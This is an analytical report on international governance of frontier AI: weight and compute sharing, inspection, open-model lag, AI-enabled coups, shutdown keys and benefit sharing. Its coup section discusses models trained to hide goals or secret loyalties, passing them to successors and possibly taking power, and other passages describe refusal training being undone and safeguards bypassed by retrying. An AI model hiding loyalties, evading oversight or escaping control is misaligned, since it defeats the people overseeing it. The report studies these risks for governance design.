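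Most people would have to use the weights through somebody else's data centre. If any data centre could sell access, competition would push the price towards the cost of computing. Mistral has published the weights of Large 4, but news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that a company needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral to offer the model as a service. A public laboratory could release a model without that condition, which would help people who lack chips more than being able to download the weights does.

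### The same file on unequal hardware

If a worldwide project gave its weights to every country, the United States could run 15 times as many copies of the model as the EU, based on Martinet and colleagues' figures for compute (75% in the United States, 15% in China, 5% in the EU and 5% everywhere else).

The Gini coefficient for ownership of the weights would be 0. For compute it would be about 0.84, even if residents within each of these four regions shared its chips equally. That is close to the figure for the more unequal version of MacAskill's coalition, and not much below the 0.90 to 0.92 for open global investment. American data centres also serve foreign customers, so the compute figure is a better measure of who controls the chips than of who uses them.

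The number of copies matters because each copy can do work. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that each chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It can then produce about 1,000 tokens a second, enough for 20 copies working at 50 tokens a second each. The 4,000 processors that trained Mistral Large 4 could run 80,000 copies as soon as training ended. A company with a million chips could run 20 million, while a country with 100 chips could run 2,000.

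If the copies do AI research, the owner of the most chips may also get the next model first. The copies would duplicate some of each other's work, so the speed of progress would rise more slowly than their number. But even if it rose only with the square root of that number, the United States, with 15 times as many copies as the EU, would progress almost four times as fast from the same starting point.

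A project that wanted its members to benefit equally would therefore have to share compute as well, and members would have to agree on a rule for whose work runs first. If the rule favored those who could pay more, poorer members would be at the same disadvantage as before.

Copyable weights help in one way, because a leading country can give away an older model and keep full use of it, losing only some sales and some security.

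### Leaving with a copy

Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data, but a departing member couldn't take a satellite with it. The interim agreements also ruled out regional systems. The permanent agreements included a procedure for setting up regional systems, but Forethought says serious competition from them began only in the 1980s. A dissatisfied European government would have had to wait a long time for a good alternative.

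A member that held a copy of the weights could leave an AI project with a working product. This would protect weak members in a way that their votes don't. If the other founders outvoted Canada on the model specification, Canada could leave and retrain its copy to follow a different one. A leading member that wanted to keep Canada's money, researchers and electricity would have a reason to compromise before Canada left.

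The threat to leave has limits, because Canada would keep today's model but lose its right to the next one. If new models quickly made old ones obsolete, a member that could not train its own would be giving up later, better models for one that would soon lose most of its value. A member with few chips could hardly run even the model it kept. Exit would therefore work best for members with moderate resources, such as a large European country with its own data centres.

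The same threat also gives the strongest member a reason not to share the file at all. An American government might accept losing some votes, but it would be much less willing to give possible rivals a complete system they could keep after a quarrel. It would probably offer access over the internet, which it could cut off, leaving its partners in much the same position as Iran was in Eurodif. The members could instead split an encrypted copy so that none could use it alone, but they would then give up most of the right to leave.

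Which effect is stronger depends on who writes the terms. In MacAskill's proposal, the United States needs the Netherlands for chipmaking machines, so the Dutch might be able to demand a copy. Most countries have nothing comparable to offer, so the ease of copying probably makes a generous deal less likely for them.

Members also couldn't check whether a country that left had deleted its copy. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors could compare its remaining uranium with the records of its enrichment plant. Copying a file uses up no material that inspectors could account for, and a hidden copy emits no radiation that they could detect.

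### Theft and the people who may look inside

Stolen weights are a finished system, whereas the centrifuge designs Khan stole still had to be built. An AI project therefore has a stronger reason to limit how many people can reach its weights. This makes outside inspection harder to allow, because inspectors would add to the number of people with access.

Suppose each member government sends 20 inspectors with full access to the weights, and each inspector has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak from *n* inspectors is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

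| Project | Inspectors | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| National project | 20 | 2% |
| Coalition of nine countries | 180 | 16% |
| Worldwide project with 193 members | 3,860 | 98% |

The 0.1% figure is invented, and careful vetting might lower it a lot. But at any given rate, a project that lets every member inspect the weights directly becomes less secure as it admits more members. A project open to all states would have to choose between accepting a high risk of leaks and having most members rely on someone else's account of what the weights contain.

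Most inspectors could do useful work without a copy of the weights, because questions and answers are tiny by comparison. At 50 tokens a second and about four bytes per token, a thousand inspectors would together receive 1.6 million bits a second. If the project limited its outgoing connection to 2 million bits a second, they could all test the model at once, but a thief would need 49 days to send out the full weights of a model the size of Large 4. The smallest compressed version that Spider's Web describes, about 298 GB, would still take two weeks. Guards would also have to stop people from carrying out a storage drive, which would be much quicker.

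Testing a model from outside isn't a full substitute for having its weights. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires them. An inspector without the weights has to trust that the model under test is the one the project uses, and may find it hard to tell whether engineers have trained a hidden loyalty into it. The few people with full access would therefore know things that the voting members didn't.

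The Manhattan Project's secrecy from Congress at least partly ended once everyone knew about the bomb. An AI project would keep needing secrecy because its latest weights would always be worth stealing, so officials who wanted to avoid scrutiny would always have a respectable reason to refuse it.

Konwinski argues that this kind of secrecy is itself unsafe. Medicine and aviation became safer, he writes, because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He concedes that even a well-funded research commons won't match the budgets of the largest private labs. Its scientists might end up inspecting weaker models than the ones that most need inspection, though he hopes that having less money would lead them to ideas the labs overlooked.

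### Releases that nobody can reverse

A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes weights loses these options permanently. Mistral found that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate among the open models it compared. But AISI says that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, refused some of AISI's test tasks, but AISI's researchers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

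Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before it released the weights. If somebody finds a serious problem now, the company can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch to it.

A board that withholds a model can still release it later, but it can't take back a model it has published. It would therefore make sense to require a larger majority for release than for delay, as MacAskill does by treating release as a major decision.

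A voting rule helps only if the members can't release the model on their own. Suppose nine countries each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to publish, and that their mistakes are independent.

- If each holds a copy and can publish it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%.
- If publication takes the votes of six members and none holds a copy, the chance is about 1 in 16,000.

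In reality, the members would read many of the same test results, so their mistakes would often coincide and the gap would be smaller, though probably still large. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Having its own copy protects a weak member from the majority, but it also lets that member override the majority.

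Inspectors could limit some of the damage by counting chips. Advanced chips come from a small number of factories, and a data centre with 100,000 of them is large and uses as much electricity as a town, so a government would find it hard to hide millions of working copies. A single copy of Large 4 would be harder to detect, because it needs only four chips, which together draw roughly as much power as two kettles.

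Chip counting would therefore help against uses of AI that take many copies, such as automating an army's planning or racing to build the next model, but it would do almost nothing about harms that need only a few. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had produced working attacks on the Firefox browser, starting from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists successes against six releases at roughly $1,000 each, which is too little computing for a treaty inspector to notice.

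### Public projects that gave their results away

Some public projects, such as the Human Genome Project, have produced information and given it to everybody. In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral prefers that project as a model for AI and calls the comparison with nuclear weapons counter-productive.

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003, with laboratories in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China. In 1996 its leaders agreed in Bermuda that laboratories should post longer stretches of DNA sequence online, ideally within 24 hours, without waiting to publish papers or apply for patents. Biologists in countries that had not helped fund the project could read the data on the same day as biologists in Washington.

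The alternative was Celera, a company founded in 1998 that also sequenced the genome and charged for access to its data. The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that were public from the start. She found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%, even though the restrictions lasted only a couple of years. This is unusually direct evidence that public control of an information project can widen its benefits.

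CERN did something similar with the World Wide Web. In April 1993 it put the Web's software in the public domain, so that anyone could copy, change or redistribute it. The University of Minnesota had just announced fees for some users of Gopher, a rival to the Web, and Gopher soon lost ground. Konwinski stresses that openness like CERN's wasn't inevitable, because telecom and computing companies had strong incentives to build closed systems.

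Both projects gave outsiders the product without giving them a vote. A free genome was worth most to countries with laboratories and drug companies, just as free weights are worth most to countries with chips. Still, probably no nuclear project has spread its benefits so widely or so fast.

These projects would probably have been less open if their products had been dangerous. In 2008 the US National Institutes of Health took pooled results from genetic studies off its public website, after researchers showed that the data could reveal whether a particular person had taken part. This was a much smaller danger than a model that can attack computer networks, but it was enough to end open access. CERN had less need to make such choices because its founders had kept it out of military work.

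One exception came in 2005, when scientists published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, after an American biosecurity board reviewed the work. But making the virus still required a laboratory and rare skills, whereas model weights work as soon as they are on the right computer. A public AI laboratory would probably publish its harmless models and withhold the dangerous ones, whatever its founders thought about openness.

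### How quickly capability spreads anyway

People with no part in the leading project can also wait for someone else to publish a similar model. Researchers measure the wait by checking how long before a new open model's release a closed model first performed as well.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
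| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

On 70 short cyber tasks run by AISI, Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up, though Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range.

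The open models were also cheaper. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index in June. A closed model had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model scored 60. In cyber work, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open model at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Chinese model Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2, but it also trailed the American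 leaders by a wide margin in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder.

The real lag may be longer than these estimates, which start from a closed model's release and so miss any months when only its developer could use it. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests, which would make it look closer to the frontier than it is in ordinary use. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards caught up with earlier frontier models within a year. People without data centres may therefore get today's abilities eventually, though not in large quantities.

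All of this depends on companies being free to train large models and willing to publish them. A public monopoly could stop them. Large 4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, if each of Mistral's 4,000 processors managed about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for two months. MacAskill's draft treaty would allow this without special permission, since its limit is 50 times higher than that total. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit 20 times lower than the total, so the model would have been illegal under their consortium.

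A worldwide consortium could thus give every country a formal share in the leading project while taking away the open models that people in those countries already use. Its members might think this worthwhile if open models were about to become very dangerous, but they should count the lost access as a drawback.

### When a four-month lead is decisive

A four-month delay matters little when the rest of the work is slow. If a drug takes eight years to develop and test, a company that gets each new model four months late might finish four months later, a delay of about 4%.

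The delay matters more as AI progress speeds up. Suppose the useful work a system can do per chip doubles every *d* months. A leader four months ahead can then do 2^(4/*d*) times as much per chip as its follower.

| Time for useful work per chip to double | Advantage from a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| Half a month | 256 times |

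The EU's chip shortage puts it behind the United States by a factor of 15. If useful work per chip doubles less often than about once a month, this shortage hurts the EU more than a four-month delay does, and the EU should spend on data centres before trying to own the newest weights. If the doubling is faster, the delay hurts more. This crude comparison somewhat understates the harm from the delay, because many copies of a weak model can't always replace a few copies of a strong one.

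An intelligence explosion could produce the faster rates. The leader would also have good reason to stop publishing or selling its best models. The follower might then no longer be able to learn from them, and the lag could grow.

Even then, the lead would be decisive only if the leader could turn it into a lasting advantage before the others caught up. Designing a better chip in a week doesn't help much if the factory takes three years to build. Breaking into rivals' computers or persuading their officials might take only days, so a lead in those skills would be more dangerous than a lead in engineering.

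In cyber defence, a short lead can already matter at today's speed. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with open ones. In July, American organisations with federal approval could use Mythos 5 for this, but a hospital in Nairobi couldn't, so it may face the same attacks a few months later without having had time to prepare.

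## Whether those with a formal vote keep control

The people who run a leading project can use each model before anyone outside can. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If progress sped up, the project's managers could have far better AI than a government with votes in the project has.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to take over a state. They consider AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, and they think even established democracies would be vulnerable. Like a constitution, an AI project's charter can name millions of principals, but somebody has to be able to enforce it.

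### Why rulers might stop needing people

The argument has four steps:

1. Every ruler so far, including every dictator, has depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.
2. AI and robots may become able to do these people's jobs.
3. Someone has to decide whose orders an AI workforce follows, and what it does when those orders conflict with the law.
4. Whoever decides this could make the AI loyal to one person, who might then need nobody else's consent.

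History supports the first step fairly well. Mature democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. But elsewhere a few battalions have been enough to carry one out when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. A ruler might therefore need to automate only part of an army.

The second step is less certain, especially for physical work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 with mass production. A low running cost doesn't show that a robot could replace an infantryman. However, a ruler could do much of the work of surveillance, censorship and propaganda without robots, because it is mostly office work. That work currently takes many willing employees. Citizens would also have less leverage if the government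 no longer depended on their taxes.

The third step could turn out well, because a model trained to follow the law might refuse illegal orders in every copy, whereas only some human soldiers refuse them. Davidson and his co-authors expect a lot of pressure to build military AI this way, but they still worry because a head of state has real authority and can plausibly demand obedience. It is also hard to write a specification that covers a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court disagree about what the law is. In a war, officials might deploy whatever system was ready without debating these questions.

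A model's loyalty could also be secret. Researchers have trained models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, although in 2025 this deception was basic and easy to discover. Hiding a loyalty in a major model would then have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. But if AI did the research, a project head might need little or no human help to hide a loyalty. Each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next, so a military that inspected only the finished product might be checking too late.

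Voters could lose control to a would-be ruler even if AI is very hard to align. The ruler could wrongly believe that the AI was loyal, seize power with its help, and then lose that power to the AI.

### From project to world government

MacAskill extends the argument beyond one country in Forethought's note on world government. The board of the first AGI project would by default make the final decisions about the model specification. If AGI soon led to superintelligence, the project might gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other state. For example, it could automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The board would then be a de facto world government, even if nobody had planned it.

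This depends on an intelligence explosion that is fast, sustained and concentrated enough for the project to pull far ahead before other countries or outside suppliers could stop it. MacAskill says the evidence can't rule out such an explosion. Concentration looks the hardest condition to meet, because making advanced chips requires specialised firms in several countries. A project might still make a lot of progress by improving its software and running it on chips it already had.

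He thinks a company is the least likely to reach this position because its government could restrain it, whereas only other countries could restrain a government's project. Other countries would have even less power over a coalition, which would have more military strength and fewer potential adversaries outside it, and might include the entire chip supply chain. His nine founders would have much of that chain, but not Taiwan. So although a coalition makes it harder for one member to dominate the project, it also makes it easier for the project to dominate everyone else. Whether a coalition is better overall depends on how well its internal checks work.

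A country could also use the voting rule itself to take control. After AGI, a country might increase its population very quickly, particularly if digital minds counted as citizens. If votes were allocated by population, a country of 50 million people could register two billion digital citizens and outvote India. MacAskill would therefore fix each member's share of the votes in advance, though he accepts that these shares could eventually become very disproportionate.

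### How hard each arrangement is to capture

In a national project, the head of government would command the armed forces and probably choose the project's director. That leader could use the project to seize power, or the director could use it against the leader. Courts and legislators could object, but only if they knew what was happening.

A single project would also be hard to audit. Its staff would understand hidden loyalties better than anyone outside it, and its auditing tools might have the same hidden loyalty as the models they checked. The government and army would depend on one supplier, so a single flaw could affect all their systems.

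Members of a coalition would have more reason to watch one another, because each would fear losing power to the others. MacAskill therefore expects them to insist on checks and balances, and to resist if one member became authoritarian. But the coalition he describes would have a monopoly on frontier AI, so if Canada sent engineers to inspect a model, their best tools might come from the project they were inspecting. A member that relied on American troops for its defence might also hesitate to accuse the American government of wrongdoing.

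Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that international agreements like the wartime Quebec Agreement could spread decision-making among countries. That precedent isn't very encouraging, since the United States stopped sharing nuclear weapons research with Britain in 1946.

A worldwide project would have many more members who could object, but MacAskill thinks global democratic control might raise the risk of authoritarianism. He cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral project, 31% did. These answers are only weak evidence of how the countries' representatives would vote on an AI project's board.

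Under open global investment, either the company or the host government could stop a project. Bostrom calls this a dual veto, whereas a government project needs only the government's approval. Davidson and his co-authors similarly propose contracts that would let either side veto especially dangerous developments or deployments. They think such contracts would be relatively easy to introduce and would deal with a significant part of the risk.

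The dual veto has gaps. A president and a chief executive could plan a takeover together, or either could act without telling the other. The company's veto is also weaker if the president can override it with the Defense Production Act.

If several companies were competing, the government could also use one company's AI to monitor another's for hidden loyalties. This only works if their models are about equally capable. Competition also makes a coordinated pause harder, so someone who is mainly worried about a coup should favour competition more than someone who is mainly worried about misaligned AI.

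### Five safeguards

A leader who already had a lot of power could remove many of the proposed safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors still think the safeguards would help. Removing some would require more than one party's consent, and removing others would have downsides for the leader or attract attention. Some leaders might also try to seize power only if they saw an easy opportunity.

| Safeguard | What it could prevent | Use by late 2026 | What defeats it |
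|---|---|---|---|
| A published model specification that only a supermajority can change | A quiet change in whom the AI obeys | OpenAI and Anthropic publish specifications, but can change them without a vote of outsiders | Training that departs from the text |
| Data centres in several countries | One government seizing all the compute | Common, for commercial reasons | Spare chips in the country that seizes control |
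| Shared shutdown keys | One member running the AI against the others' wishes | No known frontier project | Physical control of the site, or a copy running elsewhere |
| Encrypted weights with a divided key | One member running or retraining the model alone | No known frontier project | One unprotected copy |
| An interim charter with a fixed end | Early terms becoming permanent | Intelsat had interim terms; no known frontier project does | A member too powerful to bargain with |

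A supermajority rule protects the written specification, but engineers could still train the model to do something else. Davidson and his co-authors suggest having different teams control different stages of development. They also suggest recording a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, in several safe places. Inspectors could then confirm that the project was still using the model they had approved. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a loyalty already in the model when they approved it.

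The supermajority requirement would also need to cover the right decisions. In MacAskill's proposal, the United States could decide most everyday matters alone. Forethought says this makes the plan more feasible and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. But these matters might include who works on the training team and who can use unreleased models.

MacAskill counts when to deploy a model among the major decisions, but doesn't specify whether this covers use inside the project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) would require a supermajority vote of the board before anyone used a new model internally, and again before the model got access to more systems or data. MacAskill's coalition could adopt the same rule.

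### Moving the data centres

MacAskill would put half the project's computing power outside the United States. If the American government seized the data centres on its own territory, it would lose access to the rest. Bostrom suggests that, as a last resort, other governments could seize any data centres on their soil if the United States broke its promises to them.

The loss might not hold the United States back for long. If the useful work a system could do per chip were doubling every month, losing half its chips would set the country back by about a month. The American government could also take over private data centres, since the country has about three quarters of the world's AI compute.

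Spreading out the data centres also makes them harder to guard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights in a few places, because inspectors may need to monitor every running copy of a model. A coalition might compromise with one large site in each of three or four countries.

### How many keys should stop the AI

A data centre outside the United States could still run a model that most members wanted to stop. Bostrom mentions a mechanism in which some number of key-holders could act together to disable critical AI hardware remotely. In one version, each of *M* countries has a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message. The data centres keep running only while they receive messages from at least *N* countries, so *M* − *N* + 1 countries can stop them by withholding their messages.

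MacAskill would give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to shutdown switches, but he doesn't specify how many would have to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country decides independently and has a 70% chance of acting in time in a real emergency and a 5% chance of trying to stop the AI in a false alarm.

| Messages needed to keep running (*N*) | Countries needed to stop the AI | Chance of stopping it in a real emergency | Chance of stopping it in a false alarm | Allies the United States would need to keep it running |
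|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | Over 99.9% | 37% | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | Over 99.9% | 7% | 7 |
| 7 | 3 | 99.6% | 0.8% | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 73% | Almost zero | 3 |

The last row shows the two-thirds rule that Bostrom uses as an example. On these numbers, letting three countries stop the AI seems much better. It would catch nearly every emergency and cause few false alarms, and the United States would need six allies before it could ignore the others.

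Real governments would share intelligence and consult one another, so they would often make the same mistake. Any three countries could also threaten a shutdown to get more money or better terms. The right number of countries to require for a shutdown depends partly on how much the members trust one another not to make such threats.

Sending the messages poses a practical problem. Hastings-Woodhouse wants data centres cut off from outside networks to prevent hacking, and she points out that this rules out a remote shutdown device. In her plan, the American president would send a stop order through a designated person inside the project. Japan or Germany couldn't rely on an American official to do the same for them. They might need their own staff on site with permission to switch off the power, and the host government could still arrest those staff.

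### Dividing the weights

MacAskill would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed. One way to do this is to divide the decryption key using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Any six of the nine pieces can rebuild the key, while any five reveal nothing about it.

In a simple version, two pieces are enough to recover the key. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member gets a different point on the line. Any two members can combine their points to work out the line and find the key. A member with only one point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any height. If six pieces are required, the line is replaced by a curve that takes six points to determine.

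The United States would then need five other founders to unlock the weights. The other eight could unlock them without the United States and run the model on the half of the computing power outside the country, so they would still have a working project if the United States left. This would make their votes much more valuable, but it might also give the United States a reason to refuse the arrangement.

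These safeguards are useless if even one unprotected copy of the weights exists. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes access to a model's weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model. Engineers work with unencrypted weights throughout training, so an insider could keep a copy before the members divided the key. Running the model creates another opportunity, because the chips have to use the unencrypted weights. Once six countries had unlocked the file, someone at the data centre might be able to copy it.

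Special hardware might keep the weights encrypted except inside the chip during use. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) reviewed hardware mechanisms for purposes such as protecting access to models and verifying how people use compute, and found them largely unproven. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that protecting weights from the most capable states could take many years. Here the most likely thief would be one of those states, with half the project's data centres on its own territory.

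The members also cannot divide what researchers know. If the United States kept enough chips and most of the engineers, it could train a similar model without unlocking the old one. Dividing the weights would then delay a takeover, perhaps by months. That might give the other members enough time to respond, unless an intelligence explosion had already begun.

### Charters that expire

MacAskill wants the first charter to be temporary because he thinks designing a good government for a world with AGI is very hard, and that people would do it better after more thought and with AGI's help. A temporary charter would stop the founders from fixing permanent rules for a world they didn't yet understand. AGI's help would be less valuable if the AI secretly favoured one of the members.

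A fixed end date has little effect unless the charter specifies what happens if members can't agree on replacement terms. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so any member that liked the old terms could gain by stalling. MacAskill's draft treaty sets a deadline but no penalty for missing it. The founders could agree in advance that the American share of the votes would fall to 40% on that date if negotiations failed. That would give the United States a reason to negotiate, but also a reason to seize the project before the deadline.

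### When vetoes block safety decisions

Most of these safeguards let more people block a decision. This helps when the decision is dangerous, but some safety decisions are urgent.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal partly solves this by making it easier to stop than to continue. Any member of the technical staff who saw an imminent threat could immediately halt a training run. They might have to justify the halt to the project's internal compliance and risk teams within an hour, and if the threat was credible, the board and a senior government official would be told a few hours later. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. Toyota similarly lets anyone on a production line stop it by pulling a cord.

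A saboteur could abuse this power. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour would limit the damage. A coalition could apply the same idea to its shutdown keys, for example by letting one country stop the AI for a day but requiring three for a longer stop. If one country then raised a false alarm, the project would lose a day's work.

The process also depends on fast communication. In 1959 the American government set up a system called CRITIC to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. A coalition would have to reach nine governments at that speed, and those governments would still need to agree on what to do.

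Making it easy to stop doesn't help when the safe choice is to act. Suppose a hostile state has stolen the coalition's model and is using it to attack power grids, and engineers need to unlock the weights to train a better defensive system. Six of the nine governments would have to agree. If each had an independent 70% chance of responding in time, there would be a 27% chance that fewer than six did. An attacker could raise that chance by disrupting the members' communications first.

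Bostrom compares fast AI development to a military campaign, in which commanders in the field must use their own judgment. The faster events move, the more the outcome depends on the values and competence of a few people. Members could let the project's director take certain emergency actions, such as releasing a defensive tool, without a vote, and require the director to report each one within hours. But a director who wanted to take over could use any of these powers too.

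## People without a vote, and how much breadth matters

About nine tenths of humanity would live outside the founding countries of MacAskill's coalition. Even if the founders kept control of its AI, a farmer in Bolivia would get only what the members had promised her government or later chose to give.

### What outsiders could receive

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that a leading country or company could share: the means of building AI, such as chips, data and technical training; access to finished models, for example at lower prices in poorer countries; and money from profits, taxes or shares. Forethought's draft treaty also promises non-member countries that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty.

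About two billion people have no internet access, according to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026). A cheap AI subscription would help them only indirectly, perhaps through a clinic that used a model. In a summary of the Dennis report, which has the same title as the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis call money the most flexible option for recipients. But money may not satisfy a country that wants to shape the technology. Chips and training would help such a country more, but a leading state would be more reluctant to give them away because the recipient could use them to build dangerous systems.

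Markets might spread some of the benefits without any agreement. People in over 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models is falling quickly. But a company that sells cheaply in Kenya this year doesn't have to do so next year. With an agreement, a powerful state could use the benefits to push a weaker one into policies against its interests.

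In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, an early plan for sharing AI profits. AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any profits that were extremely large compared with the world economy. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) uses the clause as its example of deliberate sharing, as opposed to waiting for markets to spread the benefits.

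As a made-up example, suppose a company promised to give away 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the threshold would be $1.2 trillion. If the company made a $2 trillion profit, it would give away 20% of the $800 billion above the threshold, which is $160 billion, or about $20 for each person alive.

A company gives up very little by signing such a clause early, when it doesn't expect to make that much money. But it would pay nothing for a long time. On these terms, OpenAI would owe nothing until it earned in one year about as much as investors now think the whole company is worth. By then it might be powerful enough to ignore the clause.

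### Tuvalu and India

MacAskill would reserve 10% of his project's equity for countries in good standing, which must not train frontier models without permission or attack members. People in these countries could also buy access to any models the project opened up, and trade in AI products. The draft treaty promises "a fair share of newly-valuable resources" but doesn't define "fair". A country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

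Half of the reserved equity would go to countries in equal parts, and the other half in proportion to population. Suppose the world has 8.2 billion people in 193 countries, all in good standing, so the average country has 42.5 million people. In a country of *N* people, each person's part of the project is then

(5% ÷ 8.2 billion) × (1 + 42.5 million ÷ *N*).

The 1 in the second bracket comes from the half that follows population, and it is the same everywhere. The fraction comes from the equal national shares, and it becomes enormous when *N* is small. If the project were worth $10 trillion, the stakes would look like this:

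| Country | Population | From equal national shares | From population | Value per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | $2.6 billion | $0.6 million | $259,000 |
| Kenya | 58 million | $2.6 billion | $3.5 billion | $106 |
| India | 1.46 billion | $2.6 billion | $89 billion | $63 |

Under MacAskill's formula, the average Tuvaluan would have about 4,100 times as much as the average Indian. If the whole 10% were split equally per person, everyone would have $122. About four fifths of humanity live in countries of more than 42.5 million people, and all of them would have less under the formula than under an equal split.

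These are one-off values. If the project paid out 5% of its value each year, an Indian would get about $3 a year, assuming the Indian government passed the money on. The average American's part of the US stake would have a one-off value of about $15,000, though the United States would have paid for that stake.

MacAskill wants the offer to discourage other countries from stealing models or racing. Equal national shares seem poorly suited to this, because they give Tuvalu, which has no prospect of training a frontier model, as much as India, which might have one. India's entire stake would be 0.9% of the project. A defender could reply that states expect to count equally in treaties, and that Tuvalu's stake would be only 0.03% of the equity. That is a reason to give small states something extra, but hardly a reason to divide half of the reserve without regard to population.

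### The interruption of Claude Fable 5

Foreign users can lose access to an American model within days of its release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few vetted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive ordering the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

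Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to a source cited in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). The Estonian outlet AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error and that software sending requests to the model stopped getting answers. New sessions used Claude Opus 4.8 or another default model. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* reports that developers and companies in India had just begun experimenting with the new systems.

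The two sides gave different accounts of the cause. Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests. David Sacks said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Foreign customers had no part in this argument.

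The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July. In return, the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

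Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly for foreigners. A government approval on 26 June covered only American organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for international partners. Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* mistakenly took the approval to mean that India was regaining access.

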